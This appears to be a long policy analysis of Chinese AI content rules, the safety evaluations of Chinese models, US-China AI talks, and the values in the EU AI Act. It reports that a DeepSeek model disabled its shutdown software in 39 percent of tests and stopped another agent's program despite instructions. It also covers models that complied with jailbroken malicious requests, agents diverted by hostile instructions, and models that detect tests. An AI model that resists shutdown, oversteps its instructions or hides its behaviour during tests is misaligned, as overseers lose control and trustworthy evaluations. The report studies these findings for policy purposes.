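Political behaviour doesn't always pass from a model to those built from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The research came from CTGT, a company with a commercial interest in the result, but it is consistent with the very low rates in DeepSeek's own distilled models. A foreign company that builds on a Chinese model should test the version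 it plans to use, because the original model's results may not apply.

### Cyber and biology safeguards

The three DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025 had weak safeguards against misuse. CAISI sent them openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to keep a model from refusing. R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 percent of the requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow hostile instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

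GLM-5.2, a newer model released in June 2026 by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a public jailbreak. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, although tailored attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the closed American models. But when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on software, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused.

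In CAISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. This is the closest CAISI's published work on Chinese models comes to a weapons test. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless reply would count as a safeguard failure. The result shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing to help than the American models, but not how much its answers would help someone with bad intentions.

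CAISI also used only 30 cyber requests. A model that wrongly helped with one request in 20 would still refuse all 30 in about a fifth of such tests. Unlike the service standard, though, CAISI's method includes a search for the jailbreak that works best on each model.

CAISI tested the American models with all the filters that the public would encounter, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added protection. This is the right comparison for a government worried about criminals who download a model, because those criminals won't install a filter. It is a less fair way to judge how careful Z.ai is, since the company's own service may well block requests that the downloaded model answers. CAISI itself says that tests of the hosted versions might give different results. The 2025 comparison had less of this problem because the American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model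 from OpenAI, although the single figure for that group doesn't show how gpt-oss did.

The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model, within a week of its release in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real company would be harder to attack.

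Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best American models, but it could already attack a small, badly defended business if someone told it to. Missing safeguards in an open-weight model matter more as the model becomes more capable.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tried to compare the hosted service with the weights, a comparison that CAISI's work lacks. He ran Kimi K3 once on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, and once on another company's servers without it. But he also turned off the model's reasoning in the second run, so a difference between the two can't safely be attributed to the filter.

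### Shutdown tests and what companies disclose

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They covered one of the behaviours that TC260 had described in its framework a month earlier. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests. It did so in 2 percent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interference.

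The difference between 39 and 2 percent matters for the planned mandatory standard on agents, which would have to specify the instructions used in a shutdown test. Otherwise, an assessor could explicitly order an agent to permit shutdown, see it obey almost every time, and miss a serious fault that would appear if the agent instead discovered that it was about to lose its unfinished task.

Fangcun says that DeepSeek gave it no money, computing resources or special access, which makes the result more believable. It also found that V4.1 Flash outperformed earlier V4 models on several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes the same problem in work by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory. Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score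 of 60 percent for test awareness.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have come much closer to a working, measurable limit on catastrophic risk than TC260 has in its three Safety Governance Frameworks. Their risk-management framework for advanced models sets red lines, which a model must not cross, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. They have also published reports on models tested against it. Neither organisation can stop a company from releasing a model, but the laboratory's director also chairs TC260's working group on AI, which gives the framework's thresholds an obvious route into a national standard if the CAC wants them there.

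Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. Their technical papers describe agents that exploited network access they already had and, in some cases, crashed internal systems. None reports an agent that broke out of a properly secured test environment or harmed an outside organisation. There may have been no such incidents, or companies may have told only the authorities, since Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to them but not to the public.

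### Whether content rules crowd out severe-risk work

These tests are relevant to the crowding-out hypothesis, which holds that content rules take testers and money away from work on severe risks. Few people state it outright, though China Media Project's reading of the 2025 standards comes close. If the hypothesis is right, the most heavily censored models should tend to have the weakest safeguards, and safeguards should get worse as companies put more into political compliance.

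Very few models have results on both.

| Model | Political answers | Safeguards and control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by December 2025 | Complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English | No result |
| GLM-5.2 | No result | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the longer attack tasks; answered more biology questions than American models |
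| Kimi K3 | No result | Did not refuse offensive cyber tasks |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No result | Disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a bare warning |

R1-0528 seems to support the hypothesis, since it was heavily censored and easy to misuse. But comparing the three DeepSeek models suggests the opposite, because R1-0528 was both the most censored and the most secure. Three models from one company are limited evidence, but they don't show DeepSeek trading one kind of safety for the other.

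The changes over time also fit the hypothesis poorly. GLM-5.2 was better protected than the Chinese models CAISI compared it with, and V4.1 Flash did better than its predecessors on several of Fangcun's tests. Content enforcement had not eased in the meantime. Pan and Xu describe a CAC campaign from April to July 2025 that pushed companies to filter sensitive content more strictly, and the service standard took effect that November. Chinese companies apparently improved their safeguards under these rules, though they might have done so faster without the extra work.

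The political training itself may also take few resources. In the *R1dacted* experiment, training on 30 examples changed nearly all of a small model's answers about Taiwan. A large commercial model would need many more examples, and the question banks, keyword lists and monitoring staff surely cost more than the training. But the experiment makes it hard to believe that political training uses up the computing power or technical skill a company would need for severe-risk safeguards.

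The large gap between Chinese and American models doesn't prove crowding out either. American developers have more money, and CAISI tested most of their models with filters on. Distillation may also contribute to the gap, because a developer that copies another model's skills may fail to copy its refusals. DeepSeek's distilled models lost nearly all of R1's political habits this way, and The Decoder suggests that distillation from American models may help explain why Kimi K3 trails on cyber tasks. A better comparison would include open-weight developers of similar size in countries without Chinese content rules, and test every developer's models on both political questions and severe-risk requests.

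Governments are not producing that comparison. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, while its 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measured safeguards but not political answers. Publication has also been uneven. A former American official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the government held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

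Political content control could crowd out work on severe-risk safeguards, but this evidence gives little support for that. Records of how companies divide their testers' hours between the two would be more useful than another set of model scores, though no Chinese company has an obvious reason to publish them.

### Whether regulators can reuse the content system

The opposite hypothesis is that China could use its content-control system to address severe risks. The officials who presented version 3.0 of the framework appear to hold this view, since the testing system they described closely resembles filing. ChinaTalk also hinted at it by naming its article on filing after SB 1047, a California bill on severe AI risks.

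DeepSeek shows that companies don't automatically use their methods for controlling political content to prevent misuse. R1's political answers show that the company knew how to make a model treat certain subjects differently, yet R1-0528 had very weak safeguards against misuse. The regulator asked for refusals on political subjects but hardly mentioned refusals to assist with misuse, which is a simpler explanation for the weak safeguards than a shortage of staff.

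The results for GLM-5.2 suggest how far companies could reuse their filing work for severe-risk safeguards. The model did well on single requests with an openly malicious purpose, which a company can put in a question bank and train against. It failed on long tasks in which an agent works towards an attack step by step and no single message looks very harmful. Nobody has shown that Z.ai used its filing work to achieve the better result on single requests. But if the CAC added weapons and cyber questions to the must-refuse bank, models would probably answer fewer blunt requests, with little change in what they will do as agents.

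Political answers are also easier to test, because a model that recites the official position on Taiwan during an assessment will probably recite it afterwards. Tests for shutdown and deception need to show how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested, and the scores from Neo Research suggest that some Chinese models can often detect this. A regulator would need long, realistic tasks and access to the model's reasoning and actions. Filing gives the CAC the authority to demand such access, which most governments lack, but its existing question banks would be of little use in these tests.

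The system could be reused most easily for reporting. Adding "the model disabled its shutdown software" to the incidents that companies report under the 2025 emergency guide would take one line. But outsiders might not benefit. Colville describes how Z.ai kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, then removed it and announced that future findings would go through state databases. If companies reported severe-risk results the same way, the CAC could learn a great deal about the dangers of Chinese models while foreign governments still had to download the weights and test the models themselves.

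## How foreign governments and experts have treated Chinese statements on severe risk

Foreign governments were learning about China's content rules for AI just as they began to discuss severe risk with Chinese officials. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and eleven weeks later China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Officials who have since chosen whether to deal with Beijing on AI could all have known about the content rules. Their choices are better evidence of whether the rules prevent negotiation than of whether officials believe Chinese statements on severe risk, because a government can negotiate with a country it distrusts.

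### Bletchley and the nuclear statement

Before the Bletchley summit, Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation, partly because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He kept the invitation, but China was not among the governments that agreed on the summit's second day to work with AI companies to test new models before release.

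Britain accepted China's signature on a declaration that gave a general warning, but excluded it from the part that involved access to unreleased models. China's censorship might explain the exclusion, but so might the fear of giving a rival a close look at Western technology. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed the declaration, and their presence caused much less argument, although they too punish political dissent.

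American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation included the CAC, the content regulator. The American side complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* cites this precedent in its report on a similar understanding two years later.

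The nuclear statement is weak evidence that Washington trusted Beijing, because each government had good reasons to keep humans in control of its missile launches whatever the other did, and the statement included no inspections. The statement does show that the content rules didn't stop the two governments from agreeing on one narrow limit.

### The 2026 dialogue and its two names

Talks resumed under Donald Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed on a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The former American officials it cites support the talks because they help Washington understand China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument doesn't depend on Chinese sincerity, since an official who thought every Chinese warning was propaganda could still want to hear what Chinese engineers worry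 about.

Trade officials ran the first session in September. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, names the leaders as Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Neither man regulates what Chinese chatbots may say. CAC officials may still have advised the Chinese side, as they did in Geneva, but the two countries now have a diplomatic channel for severe risk that the content regulator doesn't lead.

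During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but they announced the dialogue under different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said both leaders had agreed to the term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese announcement describes a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). The two governments also count the sessions differently. Beijing described the talks planned for November as the next round, while the American administration called them "inaugural", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

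The disagreement over names has little to do with content control. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, though most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. But governments that announce the same agreement under different names will probably find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger it, or what information each side would share.

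Yeni Şafak reports that the topics Bessent suggested included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. All of these appear in TC260's frameworks, and none requires the United States to accept a Chinese view of political speech.

### What the incident channel would need

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several American specialists' views on what could make the channel work. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel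 to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and surprises during AI research from deliberate attacks, and would want both leaders to be told quickly about any incident that touched nuclear command systems.

None of these experts names censorship as an obstacle. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. However, VOA asked about incidents, not chatbots, so the experts had little reason to bring up political answers.

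Content control could cause a practical problem, because TC260's 2025 emergency guide puts content security breaches in the same reporting procedure as cyberattacks. If Beijing took its threshold for the channel from that guide, a model that spread banned political material might count as a serious incident, and American officials would refuse to treat it as one. Negotiators could avoid this by defining the threshold by physical harm, financial loss or unauthorised access, which would leave out political content.

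### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

That exchange could expose the mixing of purposes more than any earlier talks. A Chinese official who accurately described the tests companies must run before a public launch would tell the Americans very little about weapons or loss of control. The Shanghai laboratory's evaluations would be much more useful to them, but companies don't have to run those. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri also wants the dialogue to turn to what developers must do before they release a system. If it does, Beijing may have to show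 what it requires on severe risk alone.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI start major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement would go further than the 2024 nuclear statement because it also covers conventional operations.

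There is much less evidence for the reported agreement on human control of military SI than for the 2024 nuclear statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, whereas the White House had put the nuclear statement in its published account of the 2024 meeting. In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, and that the US government hasn't explained how much human involvement is enough. Human control could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once, or that a commander must confirm each strike.

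More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. He also said that China's military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents. That aim gives China's military a reason to interpret "human involvement" loosely, and the American military has much the same reason.

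UDN reports that the two sides confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue. Sam Bresnick of CSET had told VOA that the realistic aim was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. By that standard, a meeting could succeed without producing new commitments. A meeting would be much more significant if the two sides published a definition of an incident, because either side's later conduct could then contradict it.

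### Rivalry over chips

The main dispute around the Shenzhen meeting was over computing power. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, yet the Chinese account of the summit promised closer cooperation on AI.

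Bessent also explained American policy in terms of rivalry and security. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models, which he called "dangerous" because people use them in cyberattacks. He did not mention their answers about Taiwan. In September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A country unwilling to restrain its own companies for fear of losing its lead would probably be cautious about a Chinese promise of restraint even if China had no censorship.

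### Statements that scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, have produced texts on severe risk that contain no political content. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. Under the first four, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, help substantially with weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. Under the fifth, no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four.

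Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed the statement, as did the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Hinton and Yao also signed a second statement, which calls for governments to require safety assurances from developers and to agree on verifiable red lines. It came from a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory helped convene.

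These signatures show that prominent Western scientists don't regard the Chinese system as a reason to avoid Chinese colleagues. They can't show whether the lack of political content influenced the scientists' decision to sign, because nobody asked them to sign a version that included the core socialist values. The organisers also invited people who already wanted to cooperate. The Western signatories conceded little, since they weren't vouching for any Chinese regulator and their signatures didn't bind any government.

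In March 2025, the American government added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which had helped convene the 2024 meeting, to its Entity List. The list bars American organisations from trading with listed institutions or transferring technology to them, usually because of ties to foreign military activity. According to AI Frontiers, the listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and researchers are bound to become more cautious. Military rivalry, rather than any problem with the text on severe risk that BAAI had helped produce, therefore made the institution harder to work with.

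### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The association, known as CnAISDA, is a network of existing organisations, and the last word of its Chinese name literally means "network". Its office is at Tsinghua University. AI Frontiers lists Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as the association's main public voice, together with Yao and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, has confirmed that the government backs the association. Because it is a coalition, Beijing can avoid choosing among institutions that compete for the same role.

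CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. This aim is more specific than any in TC260's first framework, and it is not paired with political content. AI Frontiers still judges that the association and the wider Chinese safety community had taken "little substantive action" against global-scale risks by 2025. It cites a lack of staff and money, Chinese companies' record on their safety commitments, and the priority Chinese leaders give to development. It also notes that DeepSeek signed the domestic pledge of December 2024 but was absent when companies renewed and slightly expanded it in July 2025.

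According to the commentary, Beijing would be more credible if CnAISDA gained a role inside China, such as testing models, because at present it mostly addresses foreign audiences. Censorship plays no part in this judgement. The commentary also credits the Shanghai laboratory with real work, which included running risk evaluations with software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the laboratory's methods moving closer to British and American ones.

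### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments have rejected DeepSeek's chatbot more openly than any other Chinese AI. Its political answers became widely known within days of its release in January 2025, but the reasons governments gave were nearly all about data and security.

| Government or authority | Action in 2025 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | Blocked the service in January | Handling of personal data |
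| Taiwan | Barred government bodies from using it, from January | Information security |
| Australia | Removed it from federal government devices in February | Security risk |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | Suspended new downloads in February | Handling of personal data |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | Asked Apple and Google in June to consider removing the app | Unlawful transfer of data to China |
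| Czech Republic | Barred it from public administration in July | Cybersecurity and Chinese state access to data |

The reasons governments give for banning an app aren't always their real ones. A privacy regulator has no power to ban an app for its answers about Tiananmen, so it will give a privacy reason whatever its staff think. Most of these governments also protect freedom of expression and would find it awkward to ban a product for its political content. Taiwanese security officials have warned about biased content in Chinese models as well as about data.

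South Korea's intelligence agency publicly complained about DeepSeek's answers, including one on the origin of kimchi that changed with the language of the question. The country's privacy regulator then suspended downloads. The app returned to South Korean app stores in April 2025, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy terms. The regulator's conditions concerned personal data and didn't require DeepSeek to change what the model said about history or politics. In this case, at least, the political answers weren't enough to keep the app out once DeepSeek had dealt with the data complaint.

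American officials have been more willing to bring politics into the discussion. In April 2025, a House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report accusing DeepSeek of slanting its answers to suit the party, as well as sending Americans' data to China, copying American models and relying on restricted chips. When CAISI published its comparison that September, the government's announcement listed the echoing of party narratives alongside the findings on hijacked agents and jailbreaks, as if all three were the same kind of shortcoming.

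Presented this way, censorship is one more reason not to buy a Chinese product. Whether Chinese leaders mean what they say about losing control of AI is a separate question. A ministry may keep DeepSeek off its computers and still believe that Beijing is afraid of autonomous cyberattacks. CAISI's 2026 reports on newer Chinese models and Bessent's complaint in November both concentrated on capability and misuse, which suggests that the models' political answers have become less important in Washington's case against Chinese AI.

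### Experts who read the same facts differently

Among expert observers, the China Media Project is the most doubtful about what "safety" means in the Chinese standards. It cites the order in which the content rules list risks, the political purpose of the tests and the loose use of words like "terrorism". Brian Tse of Concordia AI reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 *Time* essay, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He cites warnings from senior leaders, the inclusion of AI in national emergency planning, the growing number of standards and a sharp rise in Chinese papers on technical safety.

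Tse also cites, as evidence of seriousness, the assessments that services must pass before launch and the more than 3,500 AI products that the authorities had taken off the market. Both are real enforcement, but the removals came from a campaign against things like unregistered services and face-swapping apps, and the assessments are the ones in the service standard. Part of his evidence is therefore the same enforcement that China Media Project treats as evidence of regime protection. Both are partly right. The removals show that the Chinese state can discipline AI companies when it wants to, which many governments can't yet claim, but they are almost no evidence of whether it would do so over a dangerous capability.

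Tse's position also warrants some caution because Concordia AI works inside China with Chinese institutions. This work gives him knowledge that most foreign observers lack, but also a reason to present those institutions generously.

Sheehan and Singer at Carnegie avoid much of this dispute by asking only what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers worry about. They can accept both that the growing concern about loss of control is sincere and that the party still cares a great deal about information content. This seems the safest of the expert readings, although it does not settle what the leadership would give up to reduce the risk.

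These experts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. None claims that China has halted a valuable model over a severe risk, and none has shown that Chinese scientists made up their concerns for a foreign audience. They differ mainly over whether China's enforcement of content rules is evidence for or against it taking severe risks seriously.

### Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. According to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), the essay also described the AI race as one between democratic and authoritarian governments. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only damage global AI governance.

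On the same day, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which also warns about models that escape control. A sceptic could reasonably ask why an American executive's warning counts as fearmongering when a Chinese committee's similar warning counts as governance. Guo most likely objected to the terms of the proposal. A slowdown now would preserve the American lead, and Amodei had cast China as the authoritarian side of the contest. Lim, who writes from Singapore, argues that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards.

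Chinese and American views of AI may also genuinely differ. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate dwells on whether it could threaten humanity. Officials who believe they can govern a technology will prefer controls to a pause, and they may be sincere about the controls.

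Two weeks later Guo's tone was much warmer. He called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak, and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role. Neither reply involved the content rules. They show that Beijing did not yet fear AI enough to accept a slowdown proposed by a rival. The same is true of Washington, where Trump has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

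### Opinion outside the rivalry

Relatively few people in other countries trust China to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. The survey covered regulation in general, so it doesn't measure whether people believe Chinese warnings about severe risk or how much censorship contributes to their distrust. But the United States, which has no comparable system of political content control, scored closer to China than to the European Union, so something other than censorship must account for much of the distrust.

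Governments outside the rivalry have often been more welcoming than those figures suggest. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. Many countries wanted what the resolution offered and could support it without believing much about Chinese safety policy, so their support is better evidence of China's appeal as a partner than of its credibility on severe risk.

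Press coverage from two smaller countries raises doubts about the terms of the agreements, not China's motives, though two articles prove little. The Greek article on the incident channel points out that many details are still missing. The Czech article on the military understanding notes that neither side has published any rules or a way to check them. Neither article mentions censorship.

### Whether any case isolates content control

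Isolating the effect of content control would require two cases with the same rivalry and the same opportunities to check statements, but with political censorship in only one. None of the cases so far meets this standard, but a few lack one of the three factors.

The scientists' statements leave out political content. Western scientists signed them, yet the American government still restricted one of the organisers, so omitting political language didn't remove the effects of rivalry. The Gulf states also practise censorship but have much less rivalry with the United States. In 2025 the United States approved large sales of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with security conditions, while it kept comparable chips from China. Washington is evidently willing to entrust powerful AI hardware to governments that suppress dissent if it regards them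 as partners. In South Korea, DeepSeek resolved an objection about data and returned to app stores without changing its political answers.

The cases suggest that content control has influenced foreign governments less than rivalry and worries about data have. They are much better evidence about access and cooperation than about whether governments believe one another's statements on risk. The chip sales show that the US government trusts its Gulf partners to follow conditions it can partly check, but it may have no opinion on how sincerely they fear runaway AI. Truss's objection in 2023 shows that some politicians treat political control as a reason to disregard Chinese promises, even if they lost the argument that time.

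The dialogue with Washington could show more clearly whether political content control or a lack of verification keeps the Americans from relying on Chinese safety tests. If Chinese officials presented the filing tests in an exchange on evaluation and the Americans dismissed them because so much of the material was political, content control would have done visible damage. Verification would be the obstacle if Chinese officials instead presented results on weapons, cyberattacks and shutdown, and the Americans refused to rely on them because they couldn't repeat the tests.

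## Which values European, American, British and international safety texts contain

How much a value matters in a Western AI safety text depends largely on where it appears. A recital in a European law explains the law's purpose and creates no duty by itself, but a company can lose a contract for failing to comply with a value in a procurement rule.

### The aims of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its aims, set out in Article 1, are to improve the internal market, widen the use of trustworthy AI, support innovation, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Recital 1 adds that the rules should accord with "Union values". Those listed in the EU treaty include human dignity, freedom, equality and respect for human rights.

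Article 1 of the EU AI Act states values but places no duties on companies, unlike Article 4 of China's Interim Measures, which requires providers to uphold the core socialist values. Later articles of the EU Act apply its values through binding rules. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The Act also classes certain uses as high-risk, such as software for hiring, policing or influencing elections, and the makers of these systems must assess the risks to people's rights.

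The legal scholar Pavlidis argues that fundamental rights work in the Act as legal thresholds and procedural triggers. That seems right for high-risk systems, since a threat to people's rights is often why the Act classifies a use as high-risk. But the Act doesn't require a chatbot to speak well of the Union or to avoid arguments for abolishing it.

The Act covers severe risks in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the Act, the most advanced of these pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition could cover both a pandemic and an attack on free elections. The Act leaves the sorting of such risks to a later document, the Code of Practice.

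### The request for harmonised standards

The requirements for high-risk systems are broad, so the EU relies on standards for the technical detail. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas, from risk management and datasets to human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to prove compliance themselves.

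Annex II of the request repeats the Act's list of values, including democracy and the rule of law. These values have more practical effect where the request deals with international standards. CEN and CENELEC may build on such standards only if they are consistent with "Union values and principles", and the same condition applies to terminology. A European committee would therefore have to reject a technically sound international standard that conflicted with Union values. The request doesn't explain how to recognise a conflict.

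The request also requires each standard to distinguish the clauses a company needs for legal compliance from all the others, and to include an annex matching clauses to articles of the Act. A foreign body could use this annex to see which clauses exist because of European law. Removing the values would still be difficult, because many of them are written as technical requirements. For example, a clause that tells developers to check a dataset for bias is there to protect people from discrimination, and there would be little reason to keep it without that purpose.

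The request does not cover weapons knowledge, and its closest topic to loss of control is human oversight. This is because it applies to high-risk systems, not the most advanced models.

The standards are late, so nobody can yet see how they will turn the values into requirements that a system can pass or fail. The request set a deadline of 31 August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reported in February that drafting had accelerated significantly, but a general overview of the planned standards had still not been released for public comment.

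### Who decides what fairness requires

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that much of the real rule-making would happen inside the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Companies would follow a standard because it is cheaper and safer than working out for themselves what a broad legal requirement means. But CEN and CENELEC had little experience with fundamental rights, civil society groups had trouble taking part, and the European Parliament couldn't veto the result.

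Suppose a hiring system screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate system would select 60 from the first and 40 from the second. To select 50 from each, it would have to reject ten qualified people from the first group and accept ten unqualified people from the second. A technical committee that sets the largest permitted gap in selection rates therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for equal outcomes, and statistics alone can't settle that.

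Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees AI standards. The Ombudsman then wrote to the Commission that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission described standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus. The Commission may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. However, seven of its officials follow the AI committee as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission also decides at the end whether to cite each standard, after which Parliament and the member states can object.

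This partly answers the 2021 criticism, since elected institutions do eventually have a say. It doesn't help much with the hiring example, because the Commission checks a standard against the Act, and the Act doesn't specify how large a gap between groups is tolerable.

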